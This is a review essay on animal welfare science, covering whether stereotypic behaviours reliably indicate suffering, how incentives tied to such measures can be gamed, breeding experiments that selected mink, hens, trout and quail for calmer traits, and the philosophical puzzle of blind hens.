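They began with humans, who can report how they feel, although applying the results to animals assumes that other species resemble us. Most prisoners of war in one study said they had paced, exercised repetitively or performed rituals after four weeks in solitary confinement. In Romanian orphanages, where children suffered extreme neglect, 50 to 80 per cent rocked back and forth or shifted from foot to foot.

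Another test uses things that animals will work to obtain or avoid. Mink paced no less when farmers added only a ball and a chain to chew. Tunnels with chewing objects, or a running wheel, roughly halved the pacing, and large cages full of things that mink value cut it by three quarters or more. Pacing fell further as the housing got better, which is stronger evidence than a difference between two cages.

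A related test uses threats that would have harmed an animal's ancestors, such as illness, isolation or losing a mother early. Sows living alone chewed with empty mouths and bit their bars four to five times as much by their fourth litter as at their first, while sows living in groups did little of either throughout. The solitary and group-housed sows also differed in access to straw, so isolation may not fully explain the difference.

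The fourth test uses drugs that improve mood. Anti-anxiety drugs reduced pacing in hungry hens, and fluoxetine (Prozac) reduced it in several zoo bears. When such drugs don't reduce stereotypies, Mason and Kitchenham suggest that they may not have improved the animal's mood. That is plausible, since antidepressants often fail in people too, but it means a negative result is only weak evidence against a link between stereotypies and mood.

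Finally, they asked whether the behaviour accompanies other accepted signs of poor welfare. As in 2004, the answer depended on whether they compared treatments or individuals. Treatments that increased the behaviour usually worsened the other signs, but individuals that performed more of it often did as well as their neighbours on those signs, or better.

Four behaviours passed all the tests that use animals: pacing in carnivores, repetitive jumping and route-tracing in rodents, self-injury in primates, and feather-plucking in parrots. Mason and Kitchenham conclude that when housing or husbandry causes such behaviour, the animals have had prolonged or repeated bad experiences, and that more of the behaviour generally indicates worse experiences. In *Ethological scars?* (Mason, Coleman, McCowan and colleagues, 2026), a study of laboratory macaques supports the idea that the behaviour can reflect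 bad experiences accumulated over a lifetime.

Stereotypy is a poor guide to how an animal feels at a given moment, though. Many animals pace or sway just before a meal arrives, and hungry sows perform more stereotypies after an unexpected extra meal. An inspector who arrives at feeding time will see more stereotypy than one who visits the same animals an hour later.

The review has weaknesses. It grew out of a collection of papers that Mason began in 1988, which covers mink, mice and macaques much more than farm animals, so it presents its conclusions as hypotheses to test. It also proposes calling a repetitive behaviour "abnormal" only if it reliably indicates poor welfare. For example, it classes eating faeces as probably normal in chimpanzees because those that do it tend to be sociable and to have grown up with their mothers. That is reasonable, and wild chimpanzees eat faeces too. But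 if researchers drop every behaviour that fails the tests, it becomes true by definition that abnormal repetitive behaviour indicates poor welfare.

### How an animal can suffer and score zero

Mason and Kitchenham found far more false nulls than false alarms. One cause of false nulls is that some animals' brains don't readily produce stereotypies. When researchers restricted the food of two strains of mice, DBA/2 mice began climbing their cage lids repeatedly within days. C57BL/6 mice lost just as much weight but hardly did this.

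Stereotypies can also decline because animals become inactive. When researchers shut mink in a tiny catching cage for an hour a day for a week, their stereotypies fell to very low levels and they spent much more time inactive and hiding. Months of construction noise had a similar effect on zoo cats, which paced far less and hid more while their stress markers rose. Judged by pacing alone, the noise would have seemed good for them.

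Inactivity can also hide differences between groups. Coyotes in small pens stereotyped in 8 to 9 per cent of observations, slightly more than the 6 to 7 per cent in large pens. But the coyotes in small pens were much less active. As a share of active time, stereotypy took up 17 to 19 per cent in the small pens and 8 to 10 per cent in the large ones.

The relationship between hardship and stereotypy also has thresholds and ceilings, as experiments on quail show. After one week, neither a barren cage nor a programme of unpredictable stress increased the birds' pacing much, but the two together did. After two weeks, either one alone produced a lot of pacing, and combining them seemed to add no more. Someone counting pacing quail would therefore have missed a single hardship after one week, and the addition of a second after two weeks.

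Some behaviours respond only to particular problems. Male mink scrabble at the partition when another male lives next door, and a running wheel reduces their pacing but not their scrabbling.

An increase in stereotypies can be a false sign of poorer welfare. Mink with simple toys paced more than mink without them, apparently because they were more active in general. When the researchers corrected for activity, the difference disappeared.

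Mason and Kitchenham advise against using stereotypies to compare the welfare of individuals, families, strains or species, because temperament, genes and prenatal conditions all affect how readily an animal performs them. They would use stereotypies only to compare groups of genetically similar animals whose environments differed after birth.

The direction of the error also varies. In *Effect of cage-induced stereotypies on measures of affective state and recurrent perseveration*, Novak, Bailoo and Melotti (2016) trained mice to expect something good in some arms of a maze and something bad in others, then let them into ambiguous arms. Among 44 mice of the CD-1 strain, those that stereotyped more behaved more pessimistically. This was particularly true of back-flippers, but not of mice that mouthed the bars or twirled on the cage top. Among 40 C57BL/6 mice, the researchers found no link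 between pessimism and either of the stereotypies they examined. A breeder who selected against back-flipping in CD-1 mice might therefore remove the unhappiest animals, but the same policy elsewhere would remove those doing best.

### Motionless mice and withdrawn horses

Research on inactivity suggests that some of the quiet animals in poor cages are in a state resembling depression, which makes the false nulls more serious than if the animals were merely resting. In one experiment that Mason and Kitchenham describe, the C57BL/6 mice that showed the least stereotypic behaviour spent the most time sitting motionless with their eyes open. When researchers put them in water, these mice also floated the most instead of swimming, which many scientists take as a sign of helplessness.

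Trevarthen, Davy and colleagues (2025) studied this inertness in 62 mice in *Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice*. They counted a mouse as inactive but awake if it stayed motionless with open eyes for at least 15 seconds. Mice in barren cages were inactive but awake in 2.2 per cent of the observations in which they were visible, compared with 0.9 per cent for mice in enriched cages. The researchers then moved half the mice to the other kind of cage. Inactivity rose more in mice that lost their enrichment than in mice that gained it, although neither group differed significantly from mice that were not moved.

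Among the mice that were not moved, the more inactive ones had fewer new neurons in one part of the hippocampus, a brain region where some depressed people also form fewer neurons. The link was only just statistically significant, and it was absent from the part of the hippocampus that scientists associate more with emotion. *An exploration of the postural, location- and social contact- related sub-characteristics* (Trevarthen, Resasco and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work in which an antidepressant reduced the behaviour, which is consistent with the housing results.

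Waking inactivity would be hard to use in an inspection. At a rate of 2.2 per cent, an inspector who watched 100 visible mice in barren cages for 15 seconds each would see about two cases in 25 minutes, compared with one in enriched cages. Strain is a problem here too. DBA/2 mice tended to be more inactive than C57BL/6 mice in the 2025 experiment, but some earlier experiments found the reverse.

Horses show a similar state. Fureix, Jego and colleagues (2012), in *Towards an Ethological Animal Model of Depression?*, watched 59 riding-school horses in their boxes for half an hour each. Fourteen (24 per cent) at some point stood with a stretched neck and fixed gaze, moving neither head nor ears. These withdrawn horses more often ignored a person who suddenly appeared at the door. They also seemed less sensitive to touch. Seven of the 14 reacted strongly, compared with 32 of the other 45, but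 with so few horses that difference could easily be chance.

After a day's work, the withdrawn horses had lower cortisol than the others, with a median of 6 nanograms per millilitre of blood compared with about 11. Anyone who took low cortisol as a sign of contentment would have rated them the best off. Some depressed people also have low cortisol, so Fureix and colleagues suggest that the horses' stress system had become underactive. If so, adding cortisol to a stereotypy score would still miss these horses.

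### Changing the cages or changing the animals

Suppose a label pays farms to reduce stereotypy, and one farm keeps 100 animals in barren cages. The farm can earn the money by enriching the cages, or by keeping only the animals that show little stereotypy and replacing the rest with similar ones.

| | Stereotyping animals | Other animals | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barren cages at the start | 60, with welfare 4 | 40 inactive, with welfare 2 | 3.2 |
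| Enriched cages | 10, with welfare 8 | 90, with welfare 7 | 7.1 |
| Barren cages, quiet animals only | 0 | 100 inactive, with welfare 2 | 2 |

In both kinds of cage, the stereotyping animals are better off than the others. But when the 200 animals in the first two rows are pooled, mean welfare is lower for those that stereotype (about 4.6) than for those that don't (about 5.5), because most of the stereotyping animals live in barren cages.

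Enrichment cuts the number of animals with stereotypies from 60 to 10 and more than doubles mean welfare. Keeping only the quiet animals cuts the number to zero, but mean welfare falls from 3.2 to 2. The label pays more for the second method, which is probably also cheaper. Mean welfare falls because the farm has replaced animals that were managing fairly well with animals that manage badly, not because any animal feels worse once its neighbours have gone. An inspector who also recorded inactivity would notice the change, since the number of inactive animals rises from 40 to 100.

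Removing the stereotyping animals lowers mean welfare only if the quiet animals are the worst off, and they won't always be. If the quiet animals' welfare in barren cages were 5 instead of 2, the farm would start with a mean of 4.4, and removing the stereotyping animals would raise it to 5. Twenty of the 90 reports that Mason and Latham counted fit that pattern. Enriching the cages would still do far more good, but it would still rank second on the stereotypy score.

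### Which uses survive a reward

Stereotypy works well as a measure in housing trials and also works as a warning, two uses in which nobody gains from a low count. In the trials, researchers give similar animals different cages from an early age and see which group develops less stereotypy, while also recording inactivity. For its use as a warning, Mason and Latham advise always taking stereotypy seriously as a sign of possible suffering, but never relying on it alone or assuming that animals without it are faring well.

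A farm that benefits from a low stereotypy count could lower it by culling, but also by buying animals raised in enriched cages. Mink and some mice that grow up in enriched cages and then move to barren ones stereotype less than animals that have always lived in barren cages, although Mason and Kitchenham think they probably feel worse because they have known something better. Buying such animals wouldn't lower the count reliably, since Latham and Mason (2010) note in *Frustration and perseveration in stereotypic captive animals* that they sometimes stereotype even more than animals that never had enrichment.

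A bonus could also discourage real improvements. Old animals often keep stereotyping after their housing gets better. Greening and McBride, in *Stereotypies and other abnormal behavior in welfare assessment*, think long-standing stereotypies probably no longer result from the animal's current environment. Mason and Kitchenham are less ready to dismiss them as habits, because the new housing may have come too late to help, or the behaviour may reflect a lifetime of poor welfare. Either way, a farmer who enriches the cages of old animals may see little change in the count, and could lower it faster by replacing them with young ones.

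A maximum permitted level has the same problems. Mason warned in 1991 that general rules about "acceptable" levels of stereotypy would do little to reduce suffering unless they allowed for differences in temperament and habit. Inspectors could correct for activity, as with the coyotes, but an animal that never stereotypes would still score zero.

A scheme can avoid most of this by using stereotypy to decide which housing to support, then paying farmers to provide it. The mink trials would justify paying for running wheels or large, complex cages, but not for a ball and chain. Farmers might still fail to maintain the wheels, but inspectors can check whether they turn.

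## Breeding experiments that selected for calmer or less reactive animals

A mink farmer who culls every animal that paces may have to do it again the next year, but if the tendency to pace is inherited, the culling also changes later generations. Researchers have deliberately bred mink, hens, trout and quail this way. They measure a trait in many animals, breed only from those with the highest or lowest values, and repeat the process with the offspring. The resulting population is called a selection line.

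These experiments come close to a controlled test of Goodhart's law in animals. The breeder selects on a single measure, generation after generation, and researchers can check the result against everything else they record, since none of it was used for selection.

### Heritability and correlated response

D'Eath, Conington and colleagues, in *Breeding for behavioural change in farm animals*, describe heritability as the share of the variation in a trait that is genetic and not environmental, on a scale from 0 to 1. It largely determines how fast selection works:

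change in offspring = heritability × (mean of chosen parents − mean of population)

Suppose the mink on a farm spend 20 per cent of their time on stereotypies, and a breeder picks parents that average 10 per cent. If nothing else changes, the offspring will average 17 per cent with a heritability of 0.3, but 20 per cent with a heritability of zero, however strictly the breeder selects. D'Eath and colleagues give heritabilities of about 0.1 to 0.4 for many behavioural traits, similar to those of traits that breeders already select for.

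A heritable behaviour can still depend heavily on housing. Heritability is the share of the differences among animals in one population, under one set of conditions, that is due to genetics. A heritability of 0.3 for a behaviour in mink kept in identical cages therefore doesn't predict how much a better cage would change that behaviour.

Selection also changes traits that nobody selected for, because many genes affect more than one trait. Geneticists call these changes correlated responses. They express the genetic overlap between two traits as a genetic correlation, from −1 to +1. If some of the genes that make mink pace also make them lean, breeding against pacing will produce heavier mink.

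Chance can produce a similar result. Each generation descends from a limited number of parents, so two lines may come to differ in a trait unrelated to the selected one. Most of the experiments below had only one line in each direction, which makes it hard to rule out chance as the cause of any single difference.

### Mink bred to pace less

*Stereotypic behaviour in farm mink (Neovison vison) can be reduced by selection* (Hansen, Jeppesen and Berg, 2010), a Danish study, gave the first estimate of how heritable stereotypy is. The researchers observed 1,484 adult females and counted a behaviour as stereotypy if a mink repeated it at least five times. Heritability was about 0.3, and lines bred for high and low stereotypy diverged.

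The researchers also found a negative genetic correlation between stereotypy and body weight, and another between body weight and litter size. Breeding against stereotypy should therefore make mink heavier, and heavier mink tend to carry genes for smaller litters. The data did not confirm the researchers' expectation that stereotypy would be genetically linked to general activity or to large litters.

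In *Selection against stereotypic behaviour may have contradictory consequences*, Svendsen, Hansen and colleagues compared the welfare of 139 mink from a high-stereotypy line with that of 132 from a low-stereotypy line. The low-line mink showed less stereotypic behaviour and were less active. Their droppings contained lower concentrations of cortisol metabolites (the hormone's breakdown products), which the researchers took as a sign of better welfare. Low-line mink were also heavier on average, and the two lines reproduced equally well.

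Within the high line, the mink that stereotyped most were also the most often confident in a temperament test. This agreed with earlier work that had found more fearful animals among mink that stereotype little. So the hormone results suggested that selection had helped, but the temperament results suggested that a breeder who rejects pacing mink may be keeping the more timid animals.

But the low- and high-stereotypy lines didn't clearly differ in temperament, as they should have if selection against stereotypy had made mink more fearful. D'Eath and colleagues overstate the result when they write that Svendsen and colleagues found low stereotypy "associated with high levels of fear of humans". The correlation in the high line is a reason to watch for fear in later generations, but it is weak evidence that selection had already increased it.

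The lower cortisol also may not mean better welfare, because a less reactive mink might pace less and have less cortisol without being any more content. The mink may have weighed more only because they ran about less.

Later work has not settled either question. D'Eath and colleagues, relying on Mason and Latham, wrote that mink that stereotype a lot often have weaker hormonal responses to stress. But *Animals with various forms of abnormal behaviour differ in learning performance* (Malmkvist, Díez-León and Christensen, 2024) cites three studies that found higher cortisol in stereotyping mink at rest, after handling, or both. In the paper's own experiment, cortisol varied too much between individuals to distinguish the groups.

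For that experiment, researchers screened 1,151 female mink and selected 150, including 33 pacers and 35 with no abnormal behaviour. The mink with no abnormal behaviour were in their nest boxes in nearly every observation before feeding time. In a test of telling two shapes apart, they passed an average of 1.4 of the three stages, compared with 2.1 for the pacers. Yet when a person put a stick through the mesh for 30 seconds, the mink with no abnormal behaviour sniffed it for an average of 13 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for those with abnormal behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that mink that don't pace are generally more fearful. One earlier study had found stereotyping females bolder, and Svendsen and colleagues had found no clear difference, so the three findings on fear conflict.

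Some farms didn't wait for an answer. According to D'Eath and colleagues, the Dutch mink industry was already selecting against stereotypy.

### Mink bred to approach people

Another Danish programme selected for a different trait, and its held-out measures agree much better. *The welfare of farmed mink (Mustela vison) in relation to behavioural selection* (Malmkvist and Hansen, 2001) reviews this programme, which began in 1988. Testers pushed a wooden spatula through the cage mesh and noted whether the mink sniffed it, fled, attacked or showed a mixture of these responses. They also scored how the mink reacted to a hand in the cage. Each year they used the scores to choose about 70 females and 25 males as parents for a confident line, and the same number for a fearful line. Over 11 generations they tested about 8,700 animals, including an unselected control line added in 1992.

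The researchers swapped 82 newborn kits from the confident line with 78 from the fearful line to test whether kits learned fear from their mothers. The kits still took after their biological mothers in how fearful they were. But the fearful kits got used to people, and by November, after monthly tests, they reacted no differently from the confident ones. Malmkvist and Hansen argue that regular contact could not replace breeding on a large farm because a person handles each animal too rarely.

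The confident mink also differed from fearful mink in ways nobody had selected for. They reacted differently to new objects and to a strange mink in the cage, and they were ready to mate earlier in the season. After handling, they had less cortisol in their blood, although their adrenal glands could still produce just as much when the researchers gave them ACTH, the hormone that triggers cortisol release. An anti-anxiety drug also increased their approaches to people and objects at a lower dose than the fearful mink needed.

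Malmkvist and Hansen conclude from these results that selection changed how the mink perceive a threat, not just how they express fear. The ACTH result is the most persuasive evidence because it shows that the adrenal glands worked normally. A mink with an underactive adrenal gland could be terrified and still have low cortisol, but these mink had normal glands, so the weaker response probably began in the brain. The drug result also fits this conclusion, though it could instead mean that a confident mink needs less encouragement to approach, regardless of how it feels.

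An animal that people regularly catch and move benefits from being less afraid of them. Less fear doesn't give it more space or more to do, which is probably why Malmkvist and Hansen also recommend continued research into better housing.

Researchers have also selected mink against fur-chewing, in which they suck or gnaw the fur off themselves or a cage-mate. Its heritability is about 0.3, and a few generations of selection nearly eliminated it. Low-chewing and high-chewing mink didn't differ significantly in how they spent the rest of their time or in blood measures after repeated handling, which the researchers interpreted as selection without side effects. But one hypothesis is that mink chew fur because they have too little to do, and these results don't suggest that the low-chewing mink were any less bored. With only 12 mink in each group, the comparison would also miss all but large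 differences.

### Hens bred to live together

Hens in shared cages sometimes peck each other to death, so farmers commonly trim their beaks. Breeding for egg production can make the pecking worse, because a hen may lay well partly by driving others from the feed. A breeder who picks the best individual layers may therefore be picking aggressive hens. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, more than 20 years of selection raised egg production in one commercial line, while deaths from aggression and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold.

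In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began selecting whole groups of hens instead of individuals. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed all the daughters of one father together, with their beaks intact. He kept or rejected each family based on how well the whole cage survived and laid, so a hen that killed her sisters lowered her family's score.

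| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Mean days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens living alone (9.1 per cent). Muir inferred that trimming the selected hens' beaks would not reduce deaths further.

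The unselected hens in Muir's comparison lived in single cages, so some of the fall in deaths between generations could have come from better management or a healthier year. A later comparison helps address this by including a control line in communal cages. Grit's *Breed Gentler Laying Hens* reports that 20 per cent of hens died in a line selected with the group in mind, compared with 54 per cent in the control line and 89 per cent in a commercial line.

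The hens were selected for survival and laying, so the measures to check are plumage and pecking, which were not selected for. Both improved. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) say the selected hens lost fewer feathers. In *Improving animal well-being through genetic selection*, Muir and Craig (1998) report much less feather pecking and cannibalism than in a control strain. They conclude that these hens have better welfare in cages because their beaks don't need trimming.

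That is a fair conclusion about death and wounds, which are serious harms whatever else is true of the hen. A cage can't have a high survival rate while its hens are killing one another. But the hens may mind the cage as much as before, since they still have nowhere to dustbathe or forage. The breeding method itself also involved considerable mortality, as D'Eath and colleagues note. In the second generation, about two in three hens died within the year.

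Other breeders have selected directly on feather pecking. Kjaer, Sørensen and Su (2001), in *Divergent selection on feather pecking behaviour in laying hens (Gallus gallus domesticus)*, started a high-pecking and a low-pecking line in 1996 from a White Leghorn strain that their institute had bred at random since 1970. They moved the hens to observation pens, recorded which ones pecked, and chose parents accordingly. Malmkvist and Hansen cite a heritability of up to 0.38 for this behaviour. Grams, Wellmann and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic parameters and signatures of selection in two divergent laying hen lines*, analysed 11 generations of the experiment and found a constant difference in pecking bouts between the lines from the second generation onwards.

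The unselected measures were mostly about production. *Divergent selection on feather pecking behavior in laying hens has caused differences* (Su, Kjaer and Sørensen, 2006) reports differences between the lines in egg production, egg quality and feed efficiency, measured in the fifth generation. These traits matter to a farmer but are weak evidence of how a hen feels.

Breeding hens to peck less clearly benefits the hens that would have lost their feathers. It is harder to tell whether it benefits the hens that would have pecked them, because it may have removed the urge to peck or only the habit of directing it at other hens. D'Eath and colleagues make the same distinction about docking pigs' tails to prevent tail-biting, which spares the pig that would have been bitten but leaves the biter with nothing suitable to root in or chew.

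### Trout bred for a weak cortisol response

Researchers have selected fish directly by their levels of a stress hormone. In *Modification of the plasma cortisol response to stress in rainbow trout*, Pottinger and Carrick (1999) confined trout in small tanks for three hours, once a month for five months, and measured their blood cortisol each time. They bred from the four highest and four lowest responders in each holding tank. The heritability of the response was 0.41.

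When the researchers confined the offspring, blood cortisol averaged 81 nanograms per millilitre in the low line, 126 in unselected fish and 178 in the high line. The figures for the selected lines come from the six most extreme families in each. Across all the families, the two lines differed by only about a quarter. At rest, both averaged about 8 nanograms per millilitre, so a welfare inspector who sampled undisturbed fish would have found no difference between them.

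When the offspring were still too small to give blood, Pottinger and Carrick measured corticosteroids (cortisol and related hormones) in the whole body and found more in the low line than in the high line, the opposite of what they expected. They think hormone in tissues other than blood explains this, and every later blood test showed the expected difference. But they hadn't yet established whether low-line fish release less cortisol or clear it from the blood faster. If the fish clear it faster, a low reading may be a poor measure of how strongly they reacted.

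Other measures suggest that selection also changed behaviour and brain chemistry. *Behavioral and Neuroendocrine Correlates of Selection for Stress Responsiveness in Rainbow Trout* (Øverli, Winberg and Pottinger, 2005) reports that low-line fish began eating sooner in a new tank and tended to dominate high-line fish. After stress, serotonin, dopamine and related chemicals rose less in two brain regions of low-line fish, though the pattern differed in the hypothalamus. Schjolden, Pulman and Pottinger found no difference between the lines in aggression towards an intruder or in reactions to a new object in the home tank.

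A later experiment showed that the difference in behaviour between the lines could reverse while the difference in cortisol response remained. Ruiz-Gomez, Kittilsen and colleagues moved 150 adults of each line by lorry from England to Norway (*Behavioral plasticity in rainbow trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) with divergent coping styles*, 2008). In England, the low-line fish won 12 of 16 contests against high-line fish of the same size. Just after the journey they won only 4 of 19, and the high-line fish were now quicker to feed. A year later the contests were about even, and among offspring born in Norway the low line won all 15. The low line had the lower cortisol response throughout.

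Hunger may explain the reversal, because hungry fish take more risks. On average, high-line fish lost about 12 per cent of their body weight over the journey and the fast before it, while low-line fish lost about 6 per cent. The smaller loss is perhaps the best sign that a weak cortisol response spared the low-line trout some strain. That strain is physical, though, and a fish could lose less weight while finding the journey just as unpleasant.

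Pottinger (2006), in *Context dependent differences in growth of two rainbow trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) lines*, found that low-line fish outgrew high-line fish when the two shared a tank, but not when the lines were kept separately. Pottinger suspects that the low line was simply more competitive. If so, a farm stocked entirely with low-line trout would lose the advantage, because all the fish would be equally competitive. As Muir's hens show, a breeder who tests individuals in mixed groups may choose those that do well at the others' expense.

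### Quail bred for low stress or low fear

In one of two such programmes with Japanese quail, breeders selected for a low or high level of corticosterone, the main stress hormone in birds, after brief restraint. Nearly every other trait measured in the low line changed for the better. *Stressor-Induced Changes in Open-Field Behavior of Japanese Quail* (Satterlee and Marin, 2006) lists weaker hormone responses to many other stressors, less fear in several kinds of test, greater sociability, stronger bones than the high line, and earlier maturity.

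Satterlee and Marin then tested 92 females of the 32nd generation, each alone in an unfamiliar box. Half the birds from each line had spent five minutes in a restraining cage an hour earlier. Unrestrained low-line birds walked more and froze less than all the others, while restrained low-line birds behaved like high-line birds.

The result means that selection hadn't left the birds unable to show fear, so their usual calm is more likely to be genuine. But five minutes of rough treatment removed the advantage, at least for an hour or so. The evidence isn't strong, since a formal test found no significant difference between the lines in their reaction to restraint.

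In the other programme, which began in the 1980s, French breeders selected on tonic immobility, the rigid state a frightened bird falls into when held down. By the 40th generation, the state lasted an average of 14 seconds in one line and 228 seconds in the other. Richard, Land and colleagues (2010) point out in *Human Handling and Presentation of a Novel Object Evoke Independent Dimensions* that the lines differ in many tests of fear but not in all of them.

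Two experiments tested how these lines cope with a bad environment, and their results conflict. Laurence, Houdelier and colleagues (2012), in *Japanese Quail's Genetic Background Modulates Effects of Chronic Stress on Emotional Reactivity*, subjected young females to two weeks of unpredictable noises, air jets, confinement and delayed meals. In an open arena afterwards, half of the undisturbed high-fear birds dustbathed, but none of the stressed ones did. In the low-fear line, 53 per cent of undisturbed birds and 56 per cent of stressed birds dustbathed, so low fear seemed to protect them.

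Favreau-Peigné, Calandreau and colleagues (2014), in *Emotionality Modulates the Effect of Chronic Stress on Feeding Behaviour in Birds*, used 128 females and a harsher regime, with four disturbances a day and one a night for more than three weeks. This time the low-fear birds kept further from a person after the stress. In the first half hour after a rich food they liked arrived, they also ate less of it, which may mean they had come to enjoy it less, although they still preferred it when they had a choice. High-fear birds ate as much of it as before. They had avoided people from the start, so the test of how far they kept from a person could show little further change.

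Both lines ate less overall and started laying later under the harsher regime. Low-fear quail may therefore cope with moderately difficult conditions but not with very bad ones. That would be a worthwhile benefit on a decent farm, but it would not justify keeping birds in bad conditions.

### The case for breeding and the risk of stoic animals

D'Eath and colleagues attribute many welfare problems to a mismatch between an animal and its surroundings. People usually try to change the surroundings, but changing the animal can also reduce the mismatch. Most EU pig farms, they wrote, dock tails instead of providing adequate material for rooting. If that won't change, breeding pigs that bite tails less may be the lesser evil. Breeding can also help animals live in better systems. Hens that don't peck each other are easier to keep in barns and on free range, and the case for breeding them is stronger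 if the EU phases out cages.

The Global Seafood Alliance's *Problems reduced with animals adapted to life in captivity* makes a more commercial case, suggesting that selecting fish for growth and low stress together could improve both welfare and product quality.

D'Eath and colleagues mention a concern among pig geneticists that housing and care might decline once animals are bred to tolerate worse conditions. They favour a proposal to decide first which environments are ethically acceptable, and only then to breed animals that do well in them. This would stop breeding from becoming a substitute for decent housing, provided someone enforces the minimum standard.

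D'Eath and colleagues worry more about animals they call "stoics", which still feel bad but no longer show it. They compare stoics to sheep that carry parasites yet keep growing. A farmer who looks only at growth can't tell these sheep from sheep that resist infection. Similarly, a breeder who selects cows for a good walking score might produce cows whose feet hurt just as much but who don't limp. Even a simple test can mislead. Cattle that leave a handling crate slowly may be calm or lame, and pigs with few scratches after a fight may just have blunt teeth.

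Some evidence suggests that quiet animals can be very frightened. D'Eath and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which hens of a flighty strain panicked when disturbed, but their heart rates returned to normal sooner than those of more docile hens. The docile birds may have been too scared to move. The experiment compared existing strains, so it doesn't show that selecting for calmness produces birds that are frightened but still.

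The risk of breeding animals that suffer without showing it depends on the trait selected. Selecting for less pecking or better survival benefits some animals directly, because fewer are pecked or die, even if the others are no happier. Hormone and drug tests in mink support the idea that selecting against fear of people reduces the fear itself. The risk is greatest when breeders select against stereotypy or for low cortisol, because they are selecting directly on a sign of poor welfare, and the other signs may decline with it even if welfare doesn't improve.

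Money is likely to push breeders towards such signs. D'Eath and colleagues note that breeders have little reason to include a welfare trait that doesn't pay, and that some will need special incentives. They also report that watching thousands of animals properly often costs too much, so breeding programmes use quick tests. Goodhart's law is most likely to apply when an incentive is tied to a quick test.

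### Telling an animal that minds less from one that shows less

D'Eath and colleagues recount a dispute about hens that Mills and co-workers bred in the 1980s to pace less before laying. Appleby and Hughes objected in 1991 that nobody had established whether these hens felt less frustrated without a nest. In 2007 Mason and others argued that the breeding had probably helped the hens, because pacing before laying reflects the urge to find a nest, so breeding had weakened the urge itself.

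The natural test is how hard the hens will work to reach a nest. If low-pacing hens will push only a much lighter door than unselected hens will to reach a nest, but push just as hard for food, they want the nest less. If they push as hard as unselected hens for both, they still need the nest and have only stopped pacing. The comparison with food is essential because, as D'Eath and colleagues warn, selecting animals that make little effort to change their situation could produce animals that are apathetic or bad at learning the task.

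A second test uses housing. Researchers would rear the low line and the original stock in both barren and enriched cages, and measure mood in a way that doesn't depend on stereotypy, such as the maze with ambiguous arms that Novak and colleagues used with mice. For mink, the two explanations predict different results:

| | Low line minds less | Low line only shows less |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypy in a barren cage | Low | Low |
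| Effort to reach a running wheel | Less than original stock | Same as original stock |
| Effort to reach food | Same as original stock | Same as original stock |
| Gain in mood from an enriched cage | Smaller than in original stock | Same as in original stock |

A mink that made little effort for either the wheel or the food would fit neither column and might well be the worst off.

Svendsen and colleagues judged the welfare of their lines by cortisol, temperament, growth and reproduction, but none of these measures can separate the two columns. The closest evidence comes from Malmkvist and colleagues, who gave some of their mink free use of a running wheel for ten days. Pacers turned it about 1,435 times a day, while mink with no abnormal behaviour turned it only 344 times. This suggests that mink that don't pace may have less need to run. But the mink did not have to work for access to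 the wheel, the researchers did not compare it with food, and the animals came from an ordinary farm population, not from selection lines. Mink that spend most of their time in the nest box might also have ignored the wheel out of fear or apathy.

Tests of effort take too long to run on the thousands of animals in a breeding programme, but a breeder could run them on a sample. D'Eath and colleagues similarly recommend that breeders who select on genetic markers check some animals' actual behaviour every two or three generations.

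## Thought experiments about animals altered to suffer less

Breeding experiments don't settle whether a calmer animal minds its conditions less or only shows less distress. Philosophers can avoid that uncertainty by supposing that an altered animal does suffer less and asking whether anything is still wrong. Their best-known example is the blind hen, which also exists in real life.

### The case for blind hens

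Some strains of chicken inherit blindness. In *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, the philosopher Paul Thompson repeats a puzzle he described on American public radio in 2001. He said that blind chickens "don't mind being crowded together so much as normal chickens do", and that one suggestion was for the poultry industry to switch to them. Switching would be the humane choice if what matters is each bird's welfare, but almost everybody he asked thought the idea was horrendous.

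Thompson uses "blind chicken" for any genetic change that relieves the stress of intensive farming by dulling a sense, removing a drive or altering typical behaviour. A hen with no urge to dustbathe would count. He suggests that the problem extends to selection for temperament, which would include the mink and quail programmes.

The argument for breeding blind hens has two premises:

1. Only welfare matters in how people treat animals.
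2. In the cages and barns that farms use now, blind hens have better welfare than sighted hens.
3. So farms that keep those cages and barns should breed blind hens.

*The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) discusses a version of the argument by the veterinary scientist John Webster, who rejects the first premise because he finds the conclusion unacceptable. Webster thinks people should also respect an animal's *telos*, its essential nature, or "the pigness of a pig". But anyone who dislikes the conclusion could instead reject the second premise, which can be tested by experiment.

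### Whether blind hens are better off

The second premise came from a single experiment. *The effect of ’rc’ mutation on the performance of chickens* (Ali 1983) compared blind and sighted hens in two flock sizes, with either 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres per bird. Ali and Cheng published the results in 1985. Over two months, the blind hens laid 12.7 per cent more eggs, took 44 grams less feed a day from the trough, and gained as much weight as the sighted hens. They had better plumage and less comb damage. Crowding and flock size also affected their performance less.

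Ali saw this as "circumstantial evidence" that the blind hens were under less stress. The experiment also measured the stress hormone corticosterone, white blood cells and the weight of the adrenal glands, but according to Sandøe and colleagues these showed no difference in stress. The case for better welfare therefore depends mostly on feathers, combs and eggs. An intact comb is good evidence because it shows that the hen's comb has not been injured by pecking. The extra eggs are much weaker evidence, because Ali attributed them to blind hens spending less energy on other things, and inactivity can be a sign of misery as well as of calm.

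Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, studied behaviour more closely. They compared 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted chicks from the same parents, using a different strain from Ali's. Blind and sighted birds lived separately in groups of about five, and the researchers filmed them in their home pens at six weeks.

| | Blind | Sighted |
|---|---|---|
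| Distance to nearest neighbour | 43 cm | 28 cm |
| Synchrony of behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Most frequent behaviour | Sitting | Pecking at surroundings |
| Air-pecking, circling or "star gazing" | More | Less |

The blind chicks also preened more, which can indicate frustration, and often bumped into walls and each other. They weighed as much as the others at hatching but 7.4 per cent less at six weeks. Five blind chicks in one pen died in the first week.

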